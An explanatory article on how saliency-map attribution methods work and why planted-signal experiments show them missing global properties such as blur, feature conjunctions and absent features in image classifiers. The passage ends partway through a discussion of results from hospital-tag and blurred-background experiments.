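# Why saliency maps miss global, interacting and absent features: evidence from planted signals

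## Saliency maps and the planted-signal test

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a score for its importance to one output of a model, such as the number an image classifier assigns to the class "dog". Saliency maps are also called heatmaps or pixel attributions, and software usually draws them as a coloured overlay on the image. The procedure that computes the scores is an attribution method. Some attribution methods work only on images, while others can score any input feature, such as a word in a text.

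Engineers use saliency maps mainly to check whether a network has learned the intended evidence or a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe a prominent case, a classifier of horses and cars whose heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared more often in one class than in the other, and researchers took this heatmap as proof that the classifier had learned to use it.

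### How the main methods compute the scores

One of the earliest saliency methods uses the gradient, the rate at which a class score changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) reasoned that the size of a pixel's weight in a linear model measures the pixel's importance, and that a deep network is roughly linear close to an image $I_0$: $S_c(I) \approx w^{T}I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient of the class score $S_c$ at $I_0$. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the saliency map keeps only the largest absolute value. The map shows where a small change would move the score most, but not which colour channel is responsible or whether raising its value would raise or lower the score.

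The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output.

Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value. This does not help with the flat spot, since 2 × 0 is still 0, but it changes what a score means. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) considers a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 however much is invested. After multiplication, each score measures how much of the total that investment supplied, so a large first investment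 can score higher than a small second one.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets past the flat spot by collecting gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature removed", often an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, averages each feature's gradient on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

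$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the earlier flat function, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness.

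$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness also lets programmers check the numerical approximation. Software replaces the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, the sum needs more steps.

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. For feature $i$, the rule takes every subset $S$ of the other features, measures how much the output rises when $i$ joins them, and averages the rises:

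$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are available. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. With no features available, that is the average prediction, so SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the average. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions estimate the sum from samples.

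Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first number, because that number is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value splits the output equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues worked out this case and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

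LIME treats the network as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a picture into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), grey out random selections of them, and record the network's output for each altered copy. They then fit a linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and use each superpixel's coefficient as its score.

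Occlusion is an even simpler method. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a test by Ancona and colleagues, the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

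Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which run small filters across an image and produce a feature map for each filter, showing where its pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) average the gradient of the class score over each feature map in the last convolutional layer, add the feature maps together using these averages as weights, and set negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse. In VGG and AlexNet it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. The map shows only evidence for the class, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to leave out regions that point to other classes.

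### What the baseline decides

Most of these methods need a stand-in, or baseline, for a missing feature. Integrated Gradients typically uses black, LIME and occlusion use grey, and SHAP uses an average over data. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that when people blame something, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They say a good baseline should produce an output near zero and carry no signal.

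A neutral baseline is hard to choose. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs, where a baseline of zero would represent a fatal level. In an image, black is a colour like any other, and a pixel that already has the baseline's value receives a score of zero. A blurred copy of the image is a popular alternative, but it biases the scores towards sharp detail because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. Averaging over many draws of random noise avoids a fixed colour, but the user must choose a distribution instead.

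The baseline also affects the usual way of ranking attribution methods. The Deletion metric replaces an image's highest-scoring pixels with baseline values, a few at a time, and gives the best score to the method whose choice of pixels makes the output fall fastest. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, applied it to more than 15 methods on a standard ImageNet classifier and found that the ranking of methods changed with the baseline. They proved that the best method depends on the baseline even for a linear model. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal when zeros replace the deleted pixels, while the plain gradient is optimal when random noise perturbs them. None of the existing baselines they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to what the network had seen in training. A baseline they generated for each model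 came closer to doing both.

### The planted-signal test

A saliency map can look wrong because the method misreports the network or because the network itself behaves oddly, and the two are hard to tell apart on ordinary images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested maps as a safeguard on 303,768 decisions for each of two chest X-ray networks, at the training hospital and at sites in the USA and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant region of the chest and used this to detect wrong predictions. Adding this measure to the network's own confidence never raised the area under the curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by more than 0.011. That is a poor result for a safeguard, but we cannot tell from it whether the maps misreported the networks or correctly described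 networks that used the right region and still erred.

To separate these possibilities, the experimenter has to know beforehand what the network uses. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) starts with an imaginary cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The cancer centre sees far more cancers and prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images, so a network could learn to rely on the timestamp instead of the anatomy. The planted-signal test creates this situation on purpose, in four steps.

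The experimenter adds a feature to the training images so that it predicts the label, for instance by pasting a stamp onto every cancer image. The pixels this changes are the feature's effective region. Before planting the feature, Zhou and colleagues also weaken the competing evidence by keeping each original label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then stamp the images according to the new labels. With $r = 0.5$, the anatomy does not help predict the new label, so a network that ignores the stamp is right at most half the time on average.

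**Train.** Training proceeds as usual on the altered images.

To confirm that a model relies on the planted stamp, the experimenter adds it to clean images or removes it from stamped ones, changing nothing else, and checks whether the predictions change. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) took images that the network had not assigned to the planted class and counted how many switched to it once they added the signal. They treated a network as reliant if the share exceeded 85%, and as normal if it stayed below 10% for all classes and all the signals they tested. High accuracy alone does not prove reliance on the planted feature, because networks can reach the same accuracy using different features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this with a network that scored 100% on its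 training data without using the objects planted in the centre of the image.

**Score the map.** Zhou and colleagues compute the share of the total attribution that falls inside the effective region $R$, where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

If the network uses only the stamp, or even just one digit of it, the share of the map's heat inside the stamp region should be close to 1. The baseline is the share of the image that the region covers. If a stamp covers 2% of the image, a map with evenly spread heat has 2% of its heat there.

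A high share of heat on the planted signal still needs to be compared with a control. Clark and colleagues pasted a translucent watermark onto 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, and trained networks to tell the animals apart. They trained other networks with the watermark on half of each class, where it predicted nothing, and others with no watermark. The first group learned the shortcut, with an area under the curve of 0.92 on images like those it was trained on and 0.79 once the watermark no longer went with the class. Yet the maps differed little between the three groups. Across five attribution methods, whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much heat the marked area received, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced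 similar maps.

Some of the heat on watermarks in the control networks may reflect a real effect on their outputs. The control networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs (0.85, against 0.90 on clean images), which suggests that the watermark affected them. Even so, heat on a watermark is weak evidence of a learned shortcut unless a comparison network trained without the shortcut produces clearly less of it.

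### Four shortcuts in one X-ray classifier

Suppose that the cancer detector could have learned any of four shortcuts:

- **A hospital stamp.** The cancer centre prints a stamp in the corner of its images, and the general hospital does not.
- **The blur of one scanner.** The cancer centre's scanner produces slightly softer images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a real relative of this case, a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.
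- **A stamp together with a side marker.** Radiographers place a letter on the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Here the stamp counts as evidence of cancer only if the marker is also present, and neither means anything alone.
- **A missing stamp.** The general hospital stamps its images and the cancer centre does not, so that an empty corner counts as evidence of cancer.

An experimenter can plant each of these signals, train a network on it, and change the images to confirm that the network relies on it. The correct map is obvious only for the hospital stamp. The heat should fall on the stamp, and the share of attribution measures how much of it does.

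Blur is a global property, one that belongs to the whole image or to many pixels together rather than to a single place. It alters nearly every pixel, so the effective region is nearly the entire image and any map, even a random one, scores close to 1. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised the difficulty when they introduced LIME, writing that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

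The stamp and its side marker form a conjunction, a rule that needs two or more features together. A saliency map that highlights both marks doesn't show whether the network needs both or whether either would be enough. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their work on Integrated Gradients had not addressed interactions between features.

When the signal is a missing stamp, the network relies on an absence, and the evidence is in a patch of empty background. Zhou and colleagues partly allowed for this in their scoring. If one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other along the bottom, a network may recognise the second class by its bare top edge, so heat there is correct. Their scoring therefore counts heat in every area where any class could have carried a signal. A person who didn't know about the watermark would see only heat on a blank strip.

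## Global properties: what one score per pixel leaves out

The share-of-heat test does not work for scanner blur, and a stricter test would not help, because even an error-free map can leave the reader unable to tell which global property the model uses. Three toy classifiers, small enough to work through by hand, show how this happens.

### Two classifiers with the same map

Take an image of $N$ pixels, all pure red, so that each has a red value of 1 and green and blue values of 0. One classifier computes the mean red value minus the mean blue value. Another computes the mean brightness, averaging the three colour channels:

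$$f_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (R_i - B_i) \qquad\qquad f_{\text{bright}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{R_i+G_i+B_i}{3}$$

On the red image, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs ⅓. If the image turns pure blue, the first model's output falls to −1 and the second's stays at ⅓.

Both models are linear, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each colour value a score equal to its weight times the value. Input times gradient gives the same scores, and so does occlusion that blacks out one colour value at a time, as follows from the formulas that Ancona and colleagues compare. Switching to either method would therefore not help. The table lists the scores every pixel receives, multiplied by $N$ for readability.

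| Score at each pixel (times $N$) | Red minus blue | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, for red, green and blue | 1, 0, −1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Integrated Gradients, for red, green and blue | 1, 0, 0 | ⅓, 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, summed over the channels | 1 | ⅓ |
| The same, divided by the map's largest score | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows what a viewer normally sees, which is a uniformly bright square in both cases. Neither map contains a mistake, and before rescaling their scores add up to 1 and ⅓, as completeness requires.

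Each step down the table discards information. The gradients in the top row differ between the two models, because the red detector has a negative weight on blue and the brightness detector has equal weights on all three channels. Multiplying by the input sets the green and blue entries to zero, because those channels are zero in a red image. Adding up the channels then hides that only red contributed. Rescaling removes the only remaining difference between the models, the size of the total. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1 and noted that this hides the total, though they expected it to make no difference to how people perceive the maps.

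Other ways of reducing three channels to one lose different information. Summing the red detector's raw gradient across channels gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at every pixel, so the map is blank even though the model uses only colour. Simonyan and colleagues' rule of keeping the largest absolute value gives another flat map, which does not show that blue counts against the class. Ancona and colleagues left such maps out of their comparison for that reason.

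Readers of a published heatmap often cannot tell which of these reductions produced it. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audits papers that adapt Grad-CAM to networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Some clearly explain how they averaged the scores into one heatmap, but others don't describe this step.

On an ordinary photograph, the red detector's map has visible structure, which can mislead more than a flat map. The summed score of each pixel is its red value minus its blue value, so the map shows where the image is red. If the photograph shows a red barn on a green lawn, the barn is highlighted, and a viewer will probably conclude that the model recognises barns. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar effect when they multiplied a fixed image by random numbers instead of the gradient. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially when much of the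 image was empty.

### A sharpness detector that draws outlines

Now suppose that a classifier tells blurry scans from sharp ones by measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ. For a single row of $n$ grey pixels, its output is the mean squared difference between neighbours:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}(x_i - x_{i-1})^2$$

A pixel away from the ends appears in two of these terms, one with its left neighbour and one with its right. Differentiating both gives

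$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{2}{n-1}\Bigl[(x_i - x_{i-1}) - (x_{i+1} - x_i)\Bigr] = \frac{2}{n-1}\bigl(2x_i - x_{i-1} - x_{i+1}\bigr)$$

The last bracket is an edge filter. It is zero where a pixel has the same value as its neighbours and large where the brightness jumps.

The row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has one sharp edge in the middle, and the output is 1/5 = 0.2. The gradient is −0.4 at the third pixel, +0.4 at the fourth and zero everywhere else. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns the whole 0.2 to the fourth pixel, the bright one beside the edge.

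If we soften the edge into the even ramp 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, the output drops to 0.04. All five pairs of neighbours contribute equally, but the gradient is zero at every pixel except the two at the ends. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole 0.04 to the last pixel. So for a property that depends on pairs of pixels, even the location of the high scores can be a poor guide to where the signal lies.

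In a two-dimensional image, each pixel has four neighbours and the filter becomes $4x$ minus their sum. Applied to a dark horse against a plain light background, it produces a clean drawing of the horse's outline. The model's output depends only on how strongly the horse contrasts with the background and on how many pairs of neighbouring pixels lie on opposite sides of the outline. An equally dark car with an outline of the same length would produce exactly the same output, and so would the horse upside down. A viewer who saw only the drawing would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model recognises horses by their shape.

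Adebayo and colleagues derived a similar result for a very small convolutional network that slides one 3-by-3-pixel filter across the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel have a response above zero. In a smooth region, the same positions respond around every pixel, so the gradient is constant there and edges stand out. The network in their demonstration had random weights, so it had learned nothing about shape or anything else.

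They saw something similar in Inception v3, a large network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. When they replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the Integrated Gradients map. But after they had randomised only the top layers, the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones, while the absolute values still did. In this test the outline came mainly from the photograph, and the information about the model was in the signs, which many displays leave out.

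Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the tasks in these experiments confound the comparison, so some of the conclusions may reflect the tasks more than the methods. Their objection applies to the randomisation tests but not to the algebra of the sharpness detector, whose map is an edge drawing whatever the task.

### One patch out of 196

Occlusion avoids gradients, but covering one patch at a time removes little of any evidence spread across the whole image. If a global colour cast supplies the evidence evenly, covering one patch on the 14 by 14 grid of a Grad-CAM map removes 1/196 of it, or about 0.5%.

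Suppose the cast raises the score for "cancer" by 4 points, enough to take the probability from 50% to 98%. Covering one patch lowers the score by 0.02 and the probability by less than 0.04 percentage points. If a hospital stamp inside one patch added the same 4 points instead, covering that patch would return the probability to 50%. The model relies equally on both signals, but the largest value in the stamp's map is 196 times the largest value in the cast's map.

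Many plotting routines then hide how small the scores are by stretching each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the 196 scores range from 0.019 to 0.021 because of small irregularities in the network, the stretched map will show vivid hot spots that mean almost nothing.

The effect can also vanish completely if the network's output depends only on whether more than half of the image has the cast. Removing one patch then does not change the output, so every score is exactly zero. Larger squares remove more of the signal, but a square large enough to remove all of it covers the whole image, so its score does not identify a location.

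For the sharpness detector, occlusion even gives some pixels the wrong sign. Covering the second pixel of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 with mid-grey gives 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 1, 1, which raises the output from 0.2 to 0.3 because the grey square adds edges. The map therefore marks a smooth area as evidence against sharpness, and the size of the score depends on the shade of grey.

### "Where" but not "what"

Some global properties, such as an animal's colour, texture and overall form, cover only the part of the image where the animal is. Suppose one classifier measures how red an animal is and another measures how large it is. Heat on the animal's body is correct for both. The share of heat inside the effective region would also be about the same, because the two signals have nearly the same region.

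Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, built this overlap into their Two4Two images of abstract animals to challenge saliency maps. They note that real data have the same overlap, since race and gender occupy the same parts of a photograph of a face.

Critics of saliency maps often say that the maps show where a model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of a bird species classifier. Its heatmaps are almost identical across species because the heat usually falls on the head or upper body. They don't show whether the classifier relied on the colour of the plumage, its texture or the shape of the beak.

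*Explaining in Style* (2021) gives the example of a lion-versus-cheetah classifier that responds to eye size. A heatmap can highlight the eyes, but it cannot show that larger or smaller eyes would change the answer. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) trace this limitation to the choice of unit, since scores for pixels or patches can only rank pixels or patches.

Viewers see the photograph under a heatmap, so they can infer for themselves which feature of a highlighted region mattered. This works well for the hospital stamp, which is the only notable thing in its corner, but badly for a bird's head, where the viewer has to choose among colour, texture and form. Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias here, since people tend to accept highlighted edges as the explanation they already expected.

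### Texture and the cue-conflict images

Research on texture shows what researchers can learn by changing images instead of reading maps. For years, many researchers assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into objects. Visualisations like those of Zeiler and Fergus, which often highlighted object parts, partly supported this view. But a highlighted ear has both an outline and fur, so the highlight doesn't show whether the network used shape or texture.

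In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture by making images in which the two indicate different objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network, gave the original cat photograph 71% for "tabby cat" and the repainted cat 64% for "Indian elephant".

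The full test had 1,280 such images from 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, ResNet-50 in 22.1%, and three other networks in 17% to 43%. To test whether training causes the preference for texture, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on those images chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%.

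Later evidence has weakened the claim about how large the texture preference is. Style transfer also fills the background with texture, so the texture covers far more pixels than the shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) started from cue-conflict images with white backgrounds and gradually restored the background texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as more of it was restored.

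The test also uses a ratio, which doesn't show how well a network recognises either shapes or textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture an image contained (agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect). With cleaner images and a score based on how highly the network ranks the correct label among all the classes it knows, ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference.

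A network's preference between two conflicting cues does not show how much it relies on either one in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured reliance directly by suppressing one property at a time. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. It kept only 28% when they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as ears and wheels. On the 6 by 6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

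Image operations such as blurring and geometric distortion do different amounts of damage, so a larger drop in accuracy may only mean a harsher operation. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They measured how well simple hand-designed image features, independent of the networks being tested, could still separate the categories after each operation. They then compared blurring and geometric distortion at settings that did similar damage by this measure. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

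I don't think this result settles the question, because blurring also weakens contours. In Burgert and colleagues' checks, Gaussian blur reduced their combined measure of shape to 0.66 of its original value, while the edge-preserving filter they used to remove texture reduced it to 0.80. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore be a loss of local shape. They acknowledge that their conclusion also depends on the hand-designed features that set the scale.

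Which properties a classifier relies on also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and satellite images. Most of the medical classifiers lost substantial accuracy when the images were converted to grey, except on chest X-rays, which are already grey. The satellite classifiers depended heavily on texture. All of these studies drew their evidence from altered images, because a heatmap over the object is equally consistent with reliance on its texture, colour or local shape.

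### What a map does show

Even when a model uses a global property, a saliency map shows where in the image the model's evidence is, which can rule out some explanations. If the map highlights the whole of a red image evenly, the model is not relying on a stamp in one corner. If it highlights a bird's head but not the branch behind it, the search for the decisive property can start with the head.

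Signed scores for each colour channel show more than a single score per pixel does. For the red image with a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 in every channel, the red detector's scores for red, green and blue become +½, 0 and +½ (again multiplied by $N$), because both the extra red and the missing blue raise its output. The brightness detector's scores become +⅙, −⅙ and −⅙, because the missing green and blue make the image darker than the baseline. A viewer can tell from these scores that blue counts against one class and in favour of the other.

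For real photographs, *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, 2026) gives each patch a separate score for each channel, so a bird's red belly and blue head can have different colour profiles.

Scoring each colour channel separately recovers some of the colour information, but only with a suitable baseline. With a black baseline, the two detectors' channel scores on the red image are 1, 0, 0 and ⅓, 0, 0, which are identical after rescaling. Channel scores don't help show sharpness. On a grey photograph, the three channels have the same values, and each shows the same outline of the horse.

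## Planted blur, hue shift and brightness: the image experiments

Results from the toy classifiers suggest that a saliency map should do worse on a planted blur than on a planted stamp. In 2022 two groups published tests of this prediction on real networks. Zhou and colleagues planted five kinds of artefact in bird photographs, and Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds in X-rays and dog pictures. Both used convolutional networks and the attribution methods that were standard at the time. Researchers have since tested newer networks, more methods, and signals that fill the whole image.

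### Five artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues wanted a task that would be easy only with a shortcut. They started with the pairs of bird species that a ResNet-34, a mid-sized convolutional network, most often confused in a standard collection, and downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. Each network had to tell apart the two species in a pair, such as the common tern and Forster's tern.

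They then set $r = 0.5$, so that a coin flip decided whether each photograph kept its label. After the flip they added an artefact to every image with the positive label and left the negative images alone. The birds no longer predicted the label, and only the artefact did. The five artefacts imitate accidents of photography and storage, and each changes only part of the image:

| Artefact | What it does | Where | Faintest to strongest setting |
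|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Softens the image, as camera movement would | Everything outside a central circle | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Brightness | Dims the image, most strongly in the middle | A central circle | 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale of 1 |
| Hue | Shifts colours one way, then the other, from top to bottom | A vertical stripe | 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale of 1 |
| Noise | Replaces scattered pixels with random colours | A vertical stripe | 2% to 10% of the pixels |
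| Watermark | Adds "IMG" and four random digits | A random spot inside a rectangle | Letters 7 to 15 pixels high |

They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random artefact, and varied the size of the altered region. They analysed only the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy on 200 test images, which was about 70 of them. A network that ignored the artefact would be right about half the time, so accuracy this high proves that a network relied on it. A correct map should put close to 100% of its heat inside the effective region, however large that region is.

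The five methods were the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. None came close to 100% on all the artefacts. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. The last column below rescales the results so that a perfect map scores 100% and a random map, whose share of heat in the region equals the region's share of the image, scores 0%.

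| Method and artefact | Region's share of the image | Heat inside the region | Progress from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all artefacts | 40% | 69% | 48% |
| SHAP, watermark | 31% | 82% | 74% |
| SHAP, blur | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| All five methods, watermark | 31% | 56% | 36% |
| All five methods, blur | 36% | 45% | 14% |

The methods did best on watermarks and worst on blur, with brightness, hue and noise in between. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a watermark, unlike blur, resembles the objects that convolutional layers learn to detect. The maps did slightly better on images with the artefact than without it.

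LIME came last, with an average of 49%, probably because its superpixels did not separate the altered area from the rest. Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran segmentation algorithms on their own altered images. The algorithms picked out a hospital tag as a separate patch in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective on stripes and blur.

Requiring 100% of the heat to fall on the altered area is a little too strict for some of these artefacts. A network can recognise that the centre of a photograph is unnaturally dim by comparing it with the surroundings. The surroundings then affect the output, although they don't predict the label on their own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and Clark and colleagues point out that an optimal model has to use suppressors when they are available. Some heat on the unaltered part of a photograph can therefore be correct.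 But SHAP put more than half of its heat outside the blurred area, and comparisons with the sharp centre seem unlikely to account for all of it.

### Fainter artefacts, better networks and competing evidence

In the same experiments, Zhou and colleagues scored the maps at intermediate stages of training. As a network's accuracy climbs above one half, it must be relying more on the artefact, so the saliency inside the region should grow. With SHAP, it rose clearly for watermarks. For the other methods and artefacts the trend was weak or noisy, so a user comparing maps from early and late in training would not have noticed that the network was relying more on a shortcut.

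To test the effect of visibility, they trained another 100 networks, 20 for each artefact. Each group of five networks shared the same region and differed only in the strength of the artefact. A good map should not depend on that strength as long as the network uses the artefact. SHAP put more heat on watermarks as they became easier to see, and no other combination of method and artefact showed a consistent trend. An auditor needs the map mainly for faint watermarks, since large ones can be spotted without it.

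A third experiment let the birds compete with the artefact. Zhou and colleagues raised $r$, the probability that a photograph keeps its original label, from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then used the Shapley value to work out how much of the credit the altered region deserves. Let $M$ be the altered region, $O$ the rest of the image, and $a(\cdot)$ the network's accuracy when it has only those parts to go on:

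$$v_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\bigr]$$

For a near-perfect network, $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ are both 1, because the artefact fully determines the label. With no information the accuracy is ½, and with only the birds it is at most $r$. So $v_M$ is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - r)$. The credit for the two parts adds up to ½, the gain in accuracy from ½ to 1, so the region's share is at least $1.5 - r$. This is all of the credit at $r = 0.5$ and at least 70% at $r = 0.8$.

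All 120 networks in this experiment exceeded 95% accuracy. The share of heat that SHAP placed in the watermark region fell as $r$ rose, in line with the formula. The plain gradient also stayed within the range the formula allows, but only on images that had the watermark. No such pattern appeared for the other artefacts, even with SHAP, which approximates the Shapley value. SHAP divides a single prediction while the formula divides accuracy over many images, so the two need not match exactly. Still, any sensible method should give the artefact less heat when the birds become more informative.

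Based on these results, Zhou and colleagues recommended that before developers use a saliency method to audit a real network, they train a network that is certain to use a known feature and check that the method highlights it.

### Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues used more realistic tasks. Their networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognised ten breeds of dog. The planted signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. It appeared in only one class, such as the pre-puberty group for the hands.

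They did not change the labels, so a network could have ignored the signal and used the bones instead. They therefore needed the 85% and 10% thresholds to separate networks that switch to the planted class when the signal appears from networks that hardly ever do.

The four methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. To compare maps, the researchers used the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look in brightness, contrast and local structure. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons:

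- **Known signal:** the reliant network's map of an image with the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal.
- **Cause for concern:** the reliant network's map of a clean image, against a normal network's map of the same image. High similarity means that the maps give no warning unless the signal is present.
- **False alarm:** the maps that the reliant and the normal network produce for an image with the signal. High similarity means that heat on the signal does not show whether the network relies on it.

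The table gives the range over the four methods for the known-signal and false-alarm comparisons.

| Task | Tag, known signal | Blur, known signal | Tag, false alarm | Blur, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.47–0.73 |

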